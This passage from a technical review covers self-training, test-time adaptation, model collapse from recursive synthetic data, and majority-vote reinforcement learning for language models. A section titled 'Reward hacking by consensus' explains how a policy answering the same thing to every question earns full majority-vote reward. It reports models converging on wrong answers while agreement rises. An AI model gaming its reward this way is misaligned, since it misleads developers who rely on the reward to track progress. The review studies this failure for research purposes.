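so the pseudo-label changes to "ordinary". On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Sohn and colleagues found that adding distribution alignment to FixMatch lowered the error from 50.0% to 40.1% with four labels per class. On ImageNet with 1% of the labels, FixMatch did not train well without it.

The correction assumes that the gold labels reflect the true class shares. The administrator labelled five urgent and five ordinary messages. If only 5% of her archive is urgent, distribution alignment would push ordinary mail into the urgent class, so she would first need a better estimate of that share.

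### How a student can beat its teacher

A student that fits its teacher's labels perfectly will repeat every mistake. To be more accurate than the teacher, its predictions have to differ from the teacher's labels where those labels are wrong. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that this can happen if most wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours.

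Two inputs are neighbours if small changes or augmentations can turn them into the same input. A class has expansion factor c if, for any sufficiently small set of its examples, that set and its neighbours together make up at least c times as much of the class. The theorem concerns a student that minimises a weighted sum of two things, its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistency between an input and its altered versions. It requires the teacher's error to be below one third in every class and c to be above 3. Then

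student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ,

where μ is the share of examples that an alteration could carry into another class. The c in this formula can be no larger than 1 divided by the teacher's error in its worst class, so a poor teacher weakens the guarantee.

If the teacher is wrong on 10% of every class, c is 6 and μ is zero, the student's error is at most 4%. A simplified count shows why. Suppose a perfectly consistent student repeats the teacher's mistake on 3% of the examples.

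1. By expansion, those examples and their neighbours in the same class make up at least 18% of the data. A consistent student must get all of them wrong.
2. The teacher was wrong on at most 10% of the data, so at least 8% had correct pseudo-labels that the student now contradicts.
3. The student also disagrees with the teacher on the 7% of examples where it corrected a mistake. Its total disagreement is at least 15%.
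4. A classifier that is right everywhere disagrees with the teacher on only 10%, so it fits the pseudo-labels better.

The student can repeat the teacher's mistakes on up to 2% of the data before the penalty becomes too large. It may also be wrong on up to another 2% that the teacher labelled correctly, so its total error is at most 4%.

In effect, the correct labels of neighbouring examples override the scattered errors. Stronger augmentation gives every example more neighbours and so raises c, which may explain why heavy distortion helps FixMatch. But distortion that makes one class look like another also raises μ. Wei and colleagues stress that expansion is a property of the whole distribution, because the images in a training set are too far apart to be neighbours. They tested the idea on images from a generative network and found misclassified images with correctly classified neighbours.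 Their theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible student, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

The argument fails when the errors form a cluster. In the administrator's archive, the discount newsletters may closely resemble each other and have few neighbours among the other ordinary mail. If the teacher marks all of them as urgent, the set of mislabelled emails barely expands. A student can then repeat every mistake while staying consistent between neighbours and agreeing with every pseudo-label. Adding more newsletters would only reinforce the error, because the teacher would mislabel those too.

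A similar problem arises when the labelled examples come from a different part of the data than the unlabelled ones. A hospital may have diagnoses only for patients it screened, while its unlabelled records come from the general population. *Reliable Semi-Supervised Learning when Labels are Missing at Random* (Liu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two clusters that do not match the two classes. Self-training became severely overconfident and classified poorly in regions that had only unlabelled points. The paper's method assigns pseudo-labels only to inputs that look more like the labelled data than the unlabelled data, and treats the rest as uninformative about the class. This gives up some possible gains but makes the predicted probabilities more reliable.

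### When the data change slowly

If the data change over time, an old classifier may still label slightly newer data well enough to train its successor. Kumar and colleagues tested this by classifying gender in portraits of American high-school students. A network trained on photographs from 1905–1935 was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years, but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969–1973. Self-training directly on the latest photographs raised the 75% to 77%. Gradual self-training, which worked through the intervening years in order and retrained on new pseudo-labels each time, reached 84%.

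Gradual self-training helped more with handwritten digits that the researchers rotated by up to 60 degrees. It was 88% accurate on the most rotated digits, compared with 38% for self-training on all the unlabelled digits at once and 33% for direct self-training.

Errors can nevertheless build up from step to step. Kumar and colleagues bound the loss of a linear classifier after one step:

new loss ≤ β · old loss + α* + sampling error, with β = 2/(1 − ρR).

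Here ρ is the furthest that any example moves between steps, 1/R is the margin that the classifier tries to keep between its boundary and the examples, and α* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier could achieve on the new data. The loss is never smaller than the error rate. The bound requires ρ to be less than the margin, so that most examples stay on the correct side of the old boundary while the classifier labels them. Starting from a loss of α₀, the bound after T steps is

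β^(T+1) · (α₀ + sampling error).

If examples move by at most a fifth of the margin, β is 2.5. With unlimited unlabelled data, a starting loss of 0.1% then gives a bound of 24% after five steps. After seven steps the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

In the worst case, the loss grows exponentially until it reaches one half, even with unlimited unlabelled examples, and Kumar and colleagues construct data on which this happens. If the data do not change, the loss can grow only linearly, to at most (T + 1) · α₀. Errors do not accumulate when each class follows a round Gaussian distribution that moves slowly enough and the classifier starts close to the best one, because it can then recover the best classifier at every step.

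Hard labels and regularisation both had a large effect on accuracy in an experiment by Kumar and colleagues on rotated digits. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes hard labels as a small modification of the loss, but replacing them with soft labels lowered accuracy from 84% to 44%. Removing regularisation, in this case dropout and batch normalisation (a rescaling of the signals inside the network), lowered it to 46%. More data reduces the need for regularisation in ordinary supervised learning, but here ten times as many images hardly narrowed the gap between training with and without it, because the classifier needs a margin to cope with the next shift.

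How the data change also matters. Kumar and colleagues ran another version in which the share of highly rotated digits among the upright ones rose slightly at each step. The overall distribution changed slowly, but each new digit was far from anything the classifier could label reliably. Gradual self-training was only 33.5% accurate in this version, hardly better than the 33.0% from direct self-training.

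### Classifiers that keep adapting after deployment

Some classifiers keep training while in use, on inputs that are never labelled. (A later section covers language models that train on test questions.) According to *RDumb++* (2026), an influential early method called Tent adjusts the batch-normalisation parameters to reduce the entropy, or uncertainty, of the network's predictions. For two classes, entropy is 0.67 at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.1, whichever class is correct.

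Tent works well when the change in the inputs is mild or brief. On long, changing streams, the network becomes overconfident and drifts towards useless predictions. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies two shortcuts that reduce entropy without improving accuracy. The network can inflate all its logits, which raises confidence without changing the predicted classes, or it can favour one class for every input. The risk is greater when the starting model is weaker, because more of its updates start from wrong predictions.

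Later methods try to prevent collapse by filtering the updates. EATA adapts only to low-entropy inputs and skips inputs that resemble earlier ones, which delays collapse but does not prevent it under rapid change. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) describes SAR, which also drops high-entropy inputs and looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the entropy. An extended version adds penalties to stop the network's internal features from collapsing. Like any confidence threshold, these filters let through the mistakes of a network that is already overconfident.

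RDumb is a simpler method that returns the network to a stored checkpoint at regular intervals, typically every 1,000 steps. Each reset discards useful adaptation along with the accumulated errors, and because the schedule is fixed, a reset may come after the network has already collapsed. *RDumb++* and *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) look for better ways to time the resets.

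Collapse remains a problem in 2026. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) reports that most methods in the field are still based on minimising entropy. It also describes LCoTTA, a 2025 analysis which found that updates from different inputs are highly correlated, so wrong updates could add up instead of cancelling out. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* tested methods on CCC, a benchmark with long streams of continually changing image corruptions. Most existing methods failed or collapsed on its hardest level, including two that did well on the easier levels. RDumb's resets prevented collapse but made ROID, a strong method, less accurate on the easier levels. The paper's own reset scheme had the best average accuracy with every base method tested.

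Adapting to one image at a time is even harder, because a single image gives little information about how the inputs as a whole have changed. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026) found that, in simulated streams of single images, SAR and RDumb made high-entropy, unreliable predictions much of the time and occasionally collapsed. The paper's own method, SEGA, made fewer errors, but it has not yet been tested under the full complexity of a real deployment, such as the paper's example of fish-farm cameras.

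## Retraining a model on data it generated

EM and pseudo-labelling may produce wrong labels, but they reuse the same real inputs in every round. A generative model can also produce the inputs, such as text, images or measurements. If the next model trains only on that output, anything missing from it is lost to all later models. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. In simple models, collapse is certain when each generation's output replaces the earlier data, and it is much milder or absent when real data stay in the training set. Researchers still disagree about how much it threatens large models trained on the web.

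### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose a scientist draws n measurements from a bell curve with variance σ² and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood. She then discards the measurements, draws n new ones from the fitted curve, and repeats. The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Since a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, this estimate is slightly too low on average:

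expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) · old variance.

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average, and 100 generations leave 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The mean also moves. Each new mean misses the previous one by a random error, and nothing pulls it back towards the original, so it follows a random walk. After t generations, the variance of its total error is

σ² · [1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵗ].

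In the example this is 63% of σ², exactly as much as the curve has lost in expected variance.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at σ² in every generation. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that, with a fixed sample size, the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at σ². With n = 100, the median run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations, or 13% without the correction.

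Shumailov and colleagues also prove that the expected squared distance between the fitted and original distributions grows without limit. This growth comes from the mean's random walk. The shrinking variance can add only a limited amount to the distance, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025). The distance grows without limit only when averaged over runs, since in almost every run the mean's steps shrink along with the variance and the mean eventually settles.

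Rare values disappear first. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean does not change, the chance of a measurement more than three original standard deviations away drops from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million. A rare category can disappear in a single step. If 1% of an administrator's e-mails report a flood in the server room, a sample of 100 e-mails has a 37% chance of containing no flood reports, and a model that copies the sample's frequencies will then never generate one. Shumailov and colleagues show that repeating this process always ends with a single category, and that each category's chance of being the one left equals its original share. The flood reports therefore have a 99% chance of eventually vanishing. Finite samples alone cause this loss, whereas under majority-vote rewards, which the next section covers, the training signal itself rewards agreement.

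### A language model trained on its own text

The 2024 paper, published in *Nature*, brought model collapse to a wide audience. Its main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. At 34, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 34 equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words).

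The researchers made each new training set by giving the model each 64-token block of the training text and recording its prediction of the next 64 tokens. They then fine-tuned a new model on the predictions and repeated the process for several generations. In one version, later generations saw no original data. The paper reports a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. Either way, perplexity stayed well below the 115 measured before fine-tuning. In another version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly.

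The damage is easier to see in the samples than in the averages. When the prompt was a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph on architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that the original model would never have produced. Penalising repetition did not help and doubled the perplexity.

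Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the 2023 preprint's version of the same experiment less pessimistically. They describe perplexity as rising at first, then falling to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The decline may also be partly due to how Shumailov and colleagues generated the text. They used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out unusual ones even when the model has learned them.

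### Keeping the real data

Most early studies discarded the old data after every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding each new batch to all the earlier data, including the real data. Linear regression shows why the difference matters.

A linear model with d coefficients first learns from T real examples whose outcomes contain noise of variance σ². It then generates T new outcomes by adding fresh noise to its own predictions. To keep the algebra short, the proof reuses the same inputs in every round. Let wᵢ be the coefficients after round i, and let eᵢ₊₁ be the error that the next batch's noise would cause in a fit to that batch alone. If the new batch replaces the old data, then

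wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ + eᵢ₊₁.

Each round adds the same expected squared error, v = σ²d / (T − d − 1), so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) had shown. If the data accumulate, the i older batches together still give wᵢ, and the new one gives wᵢ + eᵢ₊₁. The fit to all of them is the average:

wᵢ₊₁ = (i · wᵢ + wᵢ + eᵢ₊₁) / (i + 1) = wᵢ + eᵢ₊₁ / (i + 1).

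The new noise now has a weight of only 1/(i + 1), so its squared effect is scaled by 1/(i + 1)². The total error is v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds v · π²/6, or about 1.64v.

Accumulating data also makes the training set larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third scheme. It discards the old data but generates a new set as large as the accumulated one would have been. The error still grows under this scheme, but more slowly.

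| Scheme | Error added in round i | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a set of the same size | v | 10v | 100v |
| Replace with a growing set | v/i | 2.9v | 5.2v |
| Accumulate | v/i² | 1.55v | 1.63v |

Even with accumulation, the generated data make the estimate worse. The scientist would have done better to stop after the first round, when the error was v.

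Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The next table gives the cross-entropy loss on held-out stories, where lower is better. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely words. At 1.0 the samples follow the model's probabilities, and lower values make unlikely words rarer.

| Model and sampling temperature | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulating | Round 4, replacing | Round 10, replacing |
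|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Accumulation lowered the loss slightly, perhaps because a larger training set also meant more training steps. The low temperature did far more damage under replacement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment tests whether a model stays close to its starting data, regardless of who wrote it.

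Accumulation gave weaker protection for images of faces. The test error of variational autoencoders (VAEs), a type of image generator, still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories mostly disappeared. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs theoretical cases in which models collapse rapidly even though all the data are kept, so any guarantee that accumulation prevents collapse needs further assumptions about the model.

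### When new real data keep arriving

On the web, people keep adding new text alongside the generated text, and nobody can reliably separate the two. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study this with a bell curve fitted to a growing pool of data. A share α of each new batch comes from the current fit and the rest from the true distribution, and every point counts equally in the fit. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values for any fixed α below 1. If α is 1, the squared error of the estimated mean never vanishes, but it stays below twice its initial value.

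Convergence can be extremely slow. The generated part of a batch centres on the current estimate, so only the real part pulls the estimate towards the truth. With N points in the pool, one more point reduces the remaining error by a fraction of about (1 − α)/N. The squared error from this source therefore falls in proportion to

N^(−2(1 − α)).

Sampling noise falls as 1/N. If less than half of the new data is generated, this noise falls more slowly than the error left from earlier estimates, so the estimate improves at the same rate as with real data alone. If more than half is generated, the error from earlier estimates falls more slowly and sets the rate. Halving the squared error then requires 32 times as much data when the generated fraction α is 90%, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when it is 99%.

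Retraining can still converge when the share of real data in each batch shrinks from round to round, if it shrinks slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a share that falls like 1/log t, where t is the round number, is enough for convergence, but one that falls like 1/√t is not.

Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10. Image quality stayed above its initial level whenever the new batches contained some real photographs, but it improved more slowly with a larger share of generated images. When that share was large, improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

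*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict Turgeman and Tirer's result. It finds that even a small share of low-quality synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In the regression case, the error cannot fall below a floor proportional to p²c², where p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic data are from the truth. Cutting the share from 10% to 1% lowers the floor a hundredfold but does not remove it. The results differ because the synthetic data in *Strong Model Collapse* come from a fixed, wrong rule, whereas the generator in Turgeman and Tirer's loop makes smaller errors as real data arrive. Text left on the web by an old model is closer to the fixed-rule case.

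### Filtering the generated data

Developers usually filter a model's output with a verifier before training on it. The verifier may be a person, a stronger model or a program. (A later section covers verifiers as anchors.) *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a verifier that accepts a generated example only if it fits the verifier's beliefs closely enough. Filtering reduces the random error in the next fit but may introduce bias. Over many rounds, the model converges to the centre of the verifier's beliefs.

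Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 10 and the verifier's estimates centre on 9. A model that starts at 7 improves until it reaches 9. One that starts at 12 improves until it reaches 10, then loses some of that gain as it continues to 9. A model that starts at 9.8 only gets worse. The verifier's strictness affects how fast the model moves but not where it ends up.

Yi and colleagues trained a VAE on 500 real images of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The generated digits degraded badly without a verifier, but with one they became about as sharp as those from a VAE trained on all 60,000 real images. The improvement came from information that the verifier had and the 500 images lacked.

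A model can sometimes filter its own generated data. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Llama 2 selected from its own output, and the model trained on the selection outperformed the original. A model trained on mathematics gained no accuracy from choosing its outputs by beam search. Filtering can also reduce variety, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites recent evidence that biased selection can speed up collapse.

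### The dispute over practical importance

Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that the popular account exaggerates the danger. In 28 papers they found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. One team trained an image generator on a growing mix of real and generated faces, and the generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

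Their other main objection is that developers do not delete the internet after training a model. They also calculate that, in the example with categories, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. They estimate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

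That estimate includes only the error from finite samples. Sampling methods that leave out unlikely words remove rare material however large the data set is. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) links this loss to lost skills and smaller gains from additional data. The TinyStories results at low temperature show how quickly losing rare material can do harm when no real data remain.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible and larger models as more prone to collapse. The claim about recovery seems too strong if developers can still obtain real data, since the estimates in Turgeman and Tirer's model recover from any starting error. But if 99% of the training data is generated, the recovery would be far too slow to be useful.

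The largest test at realistic proportions covers only one generation, so it cannot show what happens when the resulting models write the next training set. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. When a third of the training text consisted of web pages that another model had rephrased, training reached the same loss five to ten times faster at large data budgets. Textbooks that a model had written from outlines were riskier, as a mixture with one third textbooks eventually beat ordinary web text, but one with two thirds did worse. Rephrased pages may have been safer because they still take their content from real documents. These results are good evidence that a moderate amount of synthetic text can help.

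Both sides expect models to lose some rare material. Schaeffer and colleagues predict no catastrophic rise in average error, but cannot say how much unusual data will disappear or how quickly. Shumailov and colleagues note that low-probability events often concern marginalised groups. A model could become much worse at these cases while its average error hardly changed.

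## Training language models on their own majority answers

Training a model on its own majority answers removes rare outputs by design, not just by chance, because the method rewards only the most common answer to each question. It has raised mathematics scores considerably without gold labels. But many longer runs have ended with a model whose repeated answers to the same question almost always match but are almost always wrong.

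### The algorithm and its gains

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning). The name refers to training on the very questions the model has to answer, though other researchers have since used the same reward on separate training problems. Each round has five steps.

1. Sample several rollouts for each question, typically between 8 and 64.
2. Extract the final answer from each rollout.
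3. Take the most common answer as the pseudo-label.
4. Give each rollout a majority-vote reward, which is 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
5. Update the model to make the rewarded rollouts more probable, then start again with the updated model.

The majority answer is the one with the most votes, even if that is less than half of them. On a question with many possible wrong answers, 10% of the votes may be enough.

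Step 5 usually compares each reward with the average for the same question. Suppose five rollouts end in 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.6. Training makes the three rollouts that ended in 12 more likely, with a weight of 0.4 each, and the other two less likely, with a weight of 0.6 each. If 15 was the right answer, it becomes less likely. If all five rollouts had agreed, every weight would have been zero, and the question would have had no effect on the model.

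*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites one of the original TTRL results. On the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark, TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-vote majority from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, a single answer was right more often, on average, than the 64-vote majority had been before training.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the method with five models on six benchmarks. They scored each model after a fixed amount of training, because a user without labels could not tell when to stop. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 runs and fell in four, and the other three runs collapsed. The table shows results for two of the benchmarks.

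| Model | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | MMLU-Pro maths, before | MMLU-Pro maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 50.7% | 62.3% | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.5% | 70.9% | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.0% | 79.5% | 72.4% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.2% | 77.9% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.3% | 57.4% | 43.5% | Collapsed |

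Every model improved on MATH-500, but only two improved on MMLU-Pro, where the smallest model ended at 10.9%. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a model could score about as well by always giving the same letter.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, had less success when they trained on 1,024 separate problems instead of the test questions. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, made a lasting improvement. They did get a Llama model to learn from majority votes by preparing it first. The best preparation was training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning led to no substantial gain. How well majority-vote training works thus seems to depend heavily on what the model can do beforehand.

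### Why agreement keeps growing

He and colleagues explain the growing agreement as sharpening, meaning that training concentrates the model's probability on the answers it already favours. They consider one question at a time. Let P be the model's current distribution over rollouts, and let r(y) be the reward of rollout y. In an idealised update, the new distribution Q maximises

average of r(y) under Q − β · KL(Q‖P),

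where β sets the weight of the penalty for moving away from P. To find the best Q, define a distribution T that multiplies the probability of every rewarded rollout by e^(1/β) and then divides by a constant Z so that the total is 1:

T(y) = P(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result turns the objective into

β · log Z − β · KL(Q‖T).

The first term does not depend on Q, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when Q equals T. T is therefore the ideal update. If p is the probability that a rollout reaches the majority answer, adding up T over those rollouts gives

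p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer that starts with a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds. These figures are upper limits, since a real training step moves only part of the way. When He and colleagues checked the pattern on four problems with 1,024 rollouts each, the winning answers rose from between 7% and 15% of the votes to more than 98% after 50 steps, and the winning answer stayed the same on every problem.

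The penalty does not stop this process, because each round measures the distance from the latest model. Measuring from the original model would stop the probability in the example at 0.64. But developers often choose a very small β. When He and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from a reference model, with β = 0.005, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. This may be because the formula allows the odds to grow by a factor of e^200 at that value.

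The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is right, but sharpening can still raise accuracy. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on each of 60 yes-or-no questions and a 40% chance on each of 40 others. If it answers each question once, its expected accuracy is 52%. After complete sharpening, it always gives its majority answer, so it gets the first 60 questions right and the other 40 wrong. Its accuracy rises by eight points to 60%, although it has not learned to solve any question that it previously tended to get wrong.

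### Rewards from confidence

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out outputs such as essays. Some methods instead reward the model for being confident. An entropy reward is higher when the model is less uncertain about each next token. A self-certainty reward measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token the same probability. A third reward uses the probability of the whole response. He et al. argue that all of these rewards also sharpen the model, though their mathematical argument is less complete than the one for majority votes.

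Models rewarded for the probability of a whole response tended towards very short answers. That probability is the product of the token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. At 0.9 per token, it is about 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.00003 for a hundred. Models trained on entropy rewards often padded their answers with repetition, because these rewards are averaged over tokens and predictable filler improves the average.

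Majority votes look like a more reliable training signal than entropy. In Wang and colleagues' 30 cases, entropy led to collapse in 11, compared with three for TTRL, which uses majority votes. The evidence on self-certainty is mixed. A study by He and colleagues found it unusually stable over about 260 steps, though it hardly improved accuracy. Rahman and colleagues saw it collapse in every setting under prolonged training.

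### Accuracy rises, then falls

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, using its own majority answers as labels, with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. They trained another copy on gold labels. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote model at first matched or beat the gold-label model. Later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

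Changing the settings mostly changed when the model collapsed. Even the most stable settings led to collapse after roughly 1,000 steps. Collapse came sooner with more rollouts per problem. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, but with eight or fewer it remained stable for a full pass through the data, about 260 steps. Reusing old rewards led to collapse even sooner. When the researchers made 64 small updates on each batch of rollouts, so that most updates used rewards from an earlier version of the model, it collapsed within 20 steps.

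To see what happens to individual problems, He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems separately, one per run. These runs used an entropy reward instead of a majority vote. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong.

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of training problems. He and colleagues ran 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of 0.057 from the original model, about half the figure for 512 problems. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises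 answers to a small set without changing its general behaviour much.

Sharpening one question at a time cannot fully explain the collapse. If every question kept its original winner, as the derivation assumes, accuracy on the training problems would settle at the share of questions whose winner was right. In the example with 100 questions, it would rise from 52% to 60% and stay there.

Reward accuracy is the share of self-generated rewards that match the rewards gold labels would give. It can be high even when the pseudo-label is wrong. Suppose that, of 16 rollouts, four give the same wrong answer, which wins the vote, two give the right answer, and ten give various other wrong answers. Those ten correctly receive no reward, so reward accuracy is 10/16, or about 63%. If all 16 rollouts later give the same winning wrong answer, reward accuracy drops to zero, even though the pseudo-label hasn't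 changed.

A fall in reward accuracy may therefore reflect growing agreement alone. But if each question's majority answer stayed the same, reward accuracy could not fall below the share of questions whose majority answer was right. He et al. trained seven models until reward accuracy dropped below 1%. Unless almost every majority answer was wrong from the start, some must have switched from right to wrong, so training on some questions must have spoiled the answers to others. He et al. use the number of steps taken to reach this point as a diagnostic, which a later section covers.

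### What more votes can fix

A majority vote may be wrong because the model tends to give a wrong answer, or because a small sample of rollouts happened to favour one. Wang and colleagues separate these two errors for questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that one rollout is right. With unlimited rollouts, the vote picks the right answer if ρ is above one half and the wrong one if it is below. Wang and colleagues call a wrong result here population-majority bias. With m rollouts, there is also some probability V that the sampled winner differs from the one that unlimited rollouts would give. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is then

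V if ρ is above one half, and 1 − V if ρ is below one half.

More votes reduce V, which is at most e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²). As a result, the labels become more accurate on questions the model usually gets right and less accurate on questions it usually gets wrong.

| Votes | Right pseudo-labels when ρ = 0.6 | Right pseudo-labels when ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
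| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If a data set contains equal numbers of both kinds of question, half the pseudo-labels are right no matter how many votes the developer collects, and extra votes only make the errors more consistent.

Wang and colleagues found that using 64 rollouts instead of 16 made both the labels and the accuracy steadier on a benchmark of 83 competition problems. In experiments by He and colleagues, more rollouts brought collapse sooner. Both results fit the table, because more rollouts make the vote less noisy, and a less noisy vote reinforces the same answer in every round. This helps while the favoured answers are mostly right and does more damage when they are not.

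The winning answer's share of the vote indicates how likely it is to win again, but not whether it is correct. Wang and colleagues use this share in a method that makes gentler updates on questions with a close vote. It matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of 30 cases, but collapsed in two of the three cases where TTRL did, both on the difficult AIME25 competition problems. When a model confidently prefers a wrong answer, the vote is decisive, so the method does not soften its updates.

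### Reward hacking by consensus

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. A majority-vote reward makes this easy, because a policy that answered 0 to every question would earn full marks on all of them. The vote compares answers only within each question, so it cannot detect that every question has the same answer. (The next section covers methods that also check how well answers to different questions fit together.)

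Rahman and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as the model converged towards a single output.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 240 passes over the 30 problems of AIME25. Agreement, the average share of rollouts that gave the most common answer, kept rising and approached 100%, although the pseudo-labels were almost all wrong throughout. Accuracy fell to zero, but the untrained model was right only 0.8% of the time. The rise in agreement is more worrying, because a developer without gold labels might have taken it as a sign of progress.

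This collapse on 30 problems seems to contradict the stability that He and colleagues found with small training sets. In one of their runs on 32 problems, nearly all of the initial majority answers were wrong, yet the model still improved on a separate benchmark. Different tests may account for much of the difference. Wang and colleagues tested the model on the same problems for which it had been learning wrong answers, where sharpening should produce a score of zero. He and colleagues tested whether the damage spread to other problems. The models and training algorithms also differed, so small training sets may not be safe in general.

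### Why many wrong votes can still give a good update

Wilson and colleagues argue that looking at one question at a time misses most of what determines an update, because all questions share the same model weights and each training step adds up the changes from many questions. With 64 to 128 questions per step, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

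They compared the updates from majority-vote and gold rewards on identical rollouts. An update is a long list of changes to the weights, so two updates can be compared by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. The majority update splits into two parts:

majority update = (1 − h) · gold update + M.

The number h is the shrinkage, which makes the useful step shorter without turning it. M is the misdirection, the part at right angles to the gold update. If R is the length of M divided by the length of the gold update, the cosine between the two updates is

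(1 − h) / √((1 − h)² + R²).

When Wilson and colleagues started training Qwen3-4B-Base, h was −0.055 and R was 0.428, which gives a cosine of 0.93. After 20 steps, h was 0.020 and R was 0.239, and the cosine had risen to 0.97.

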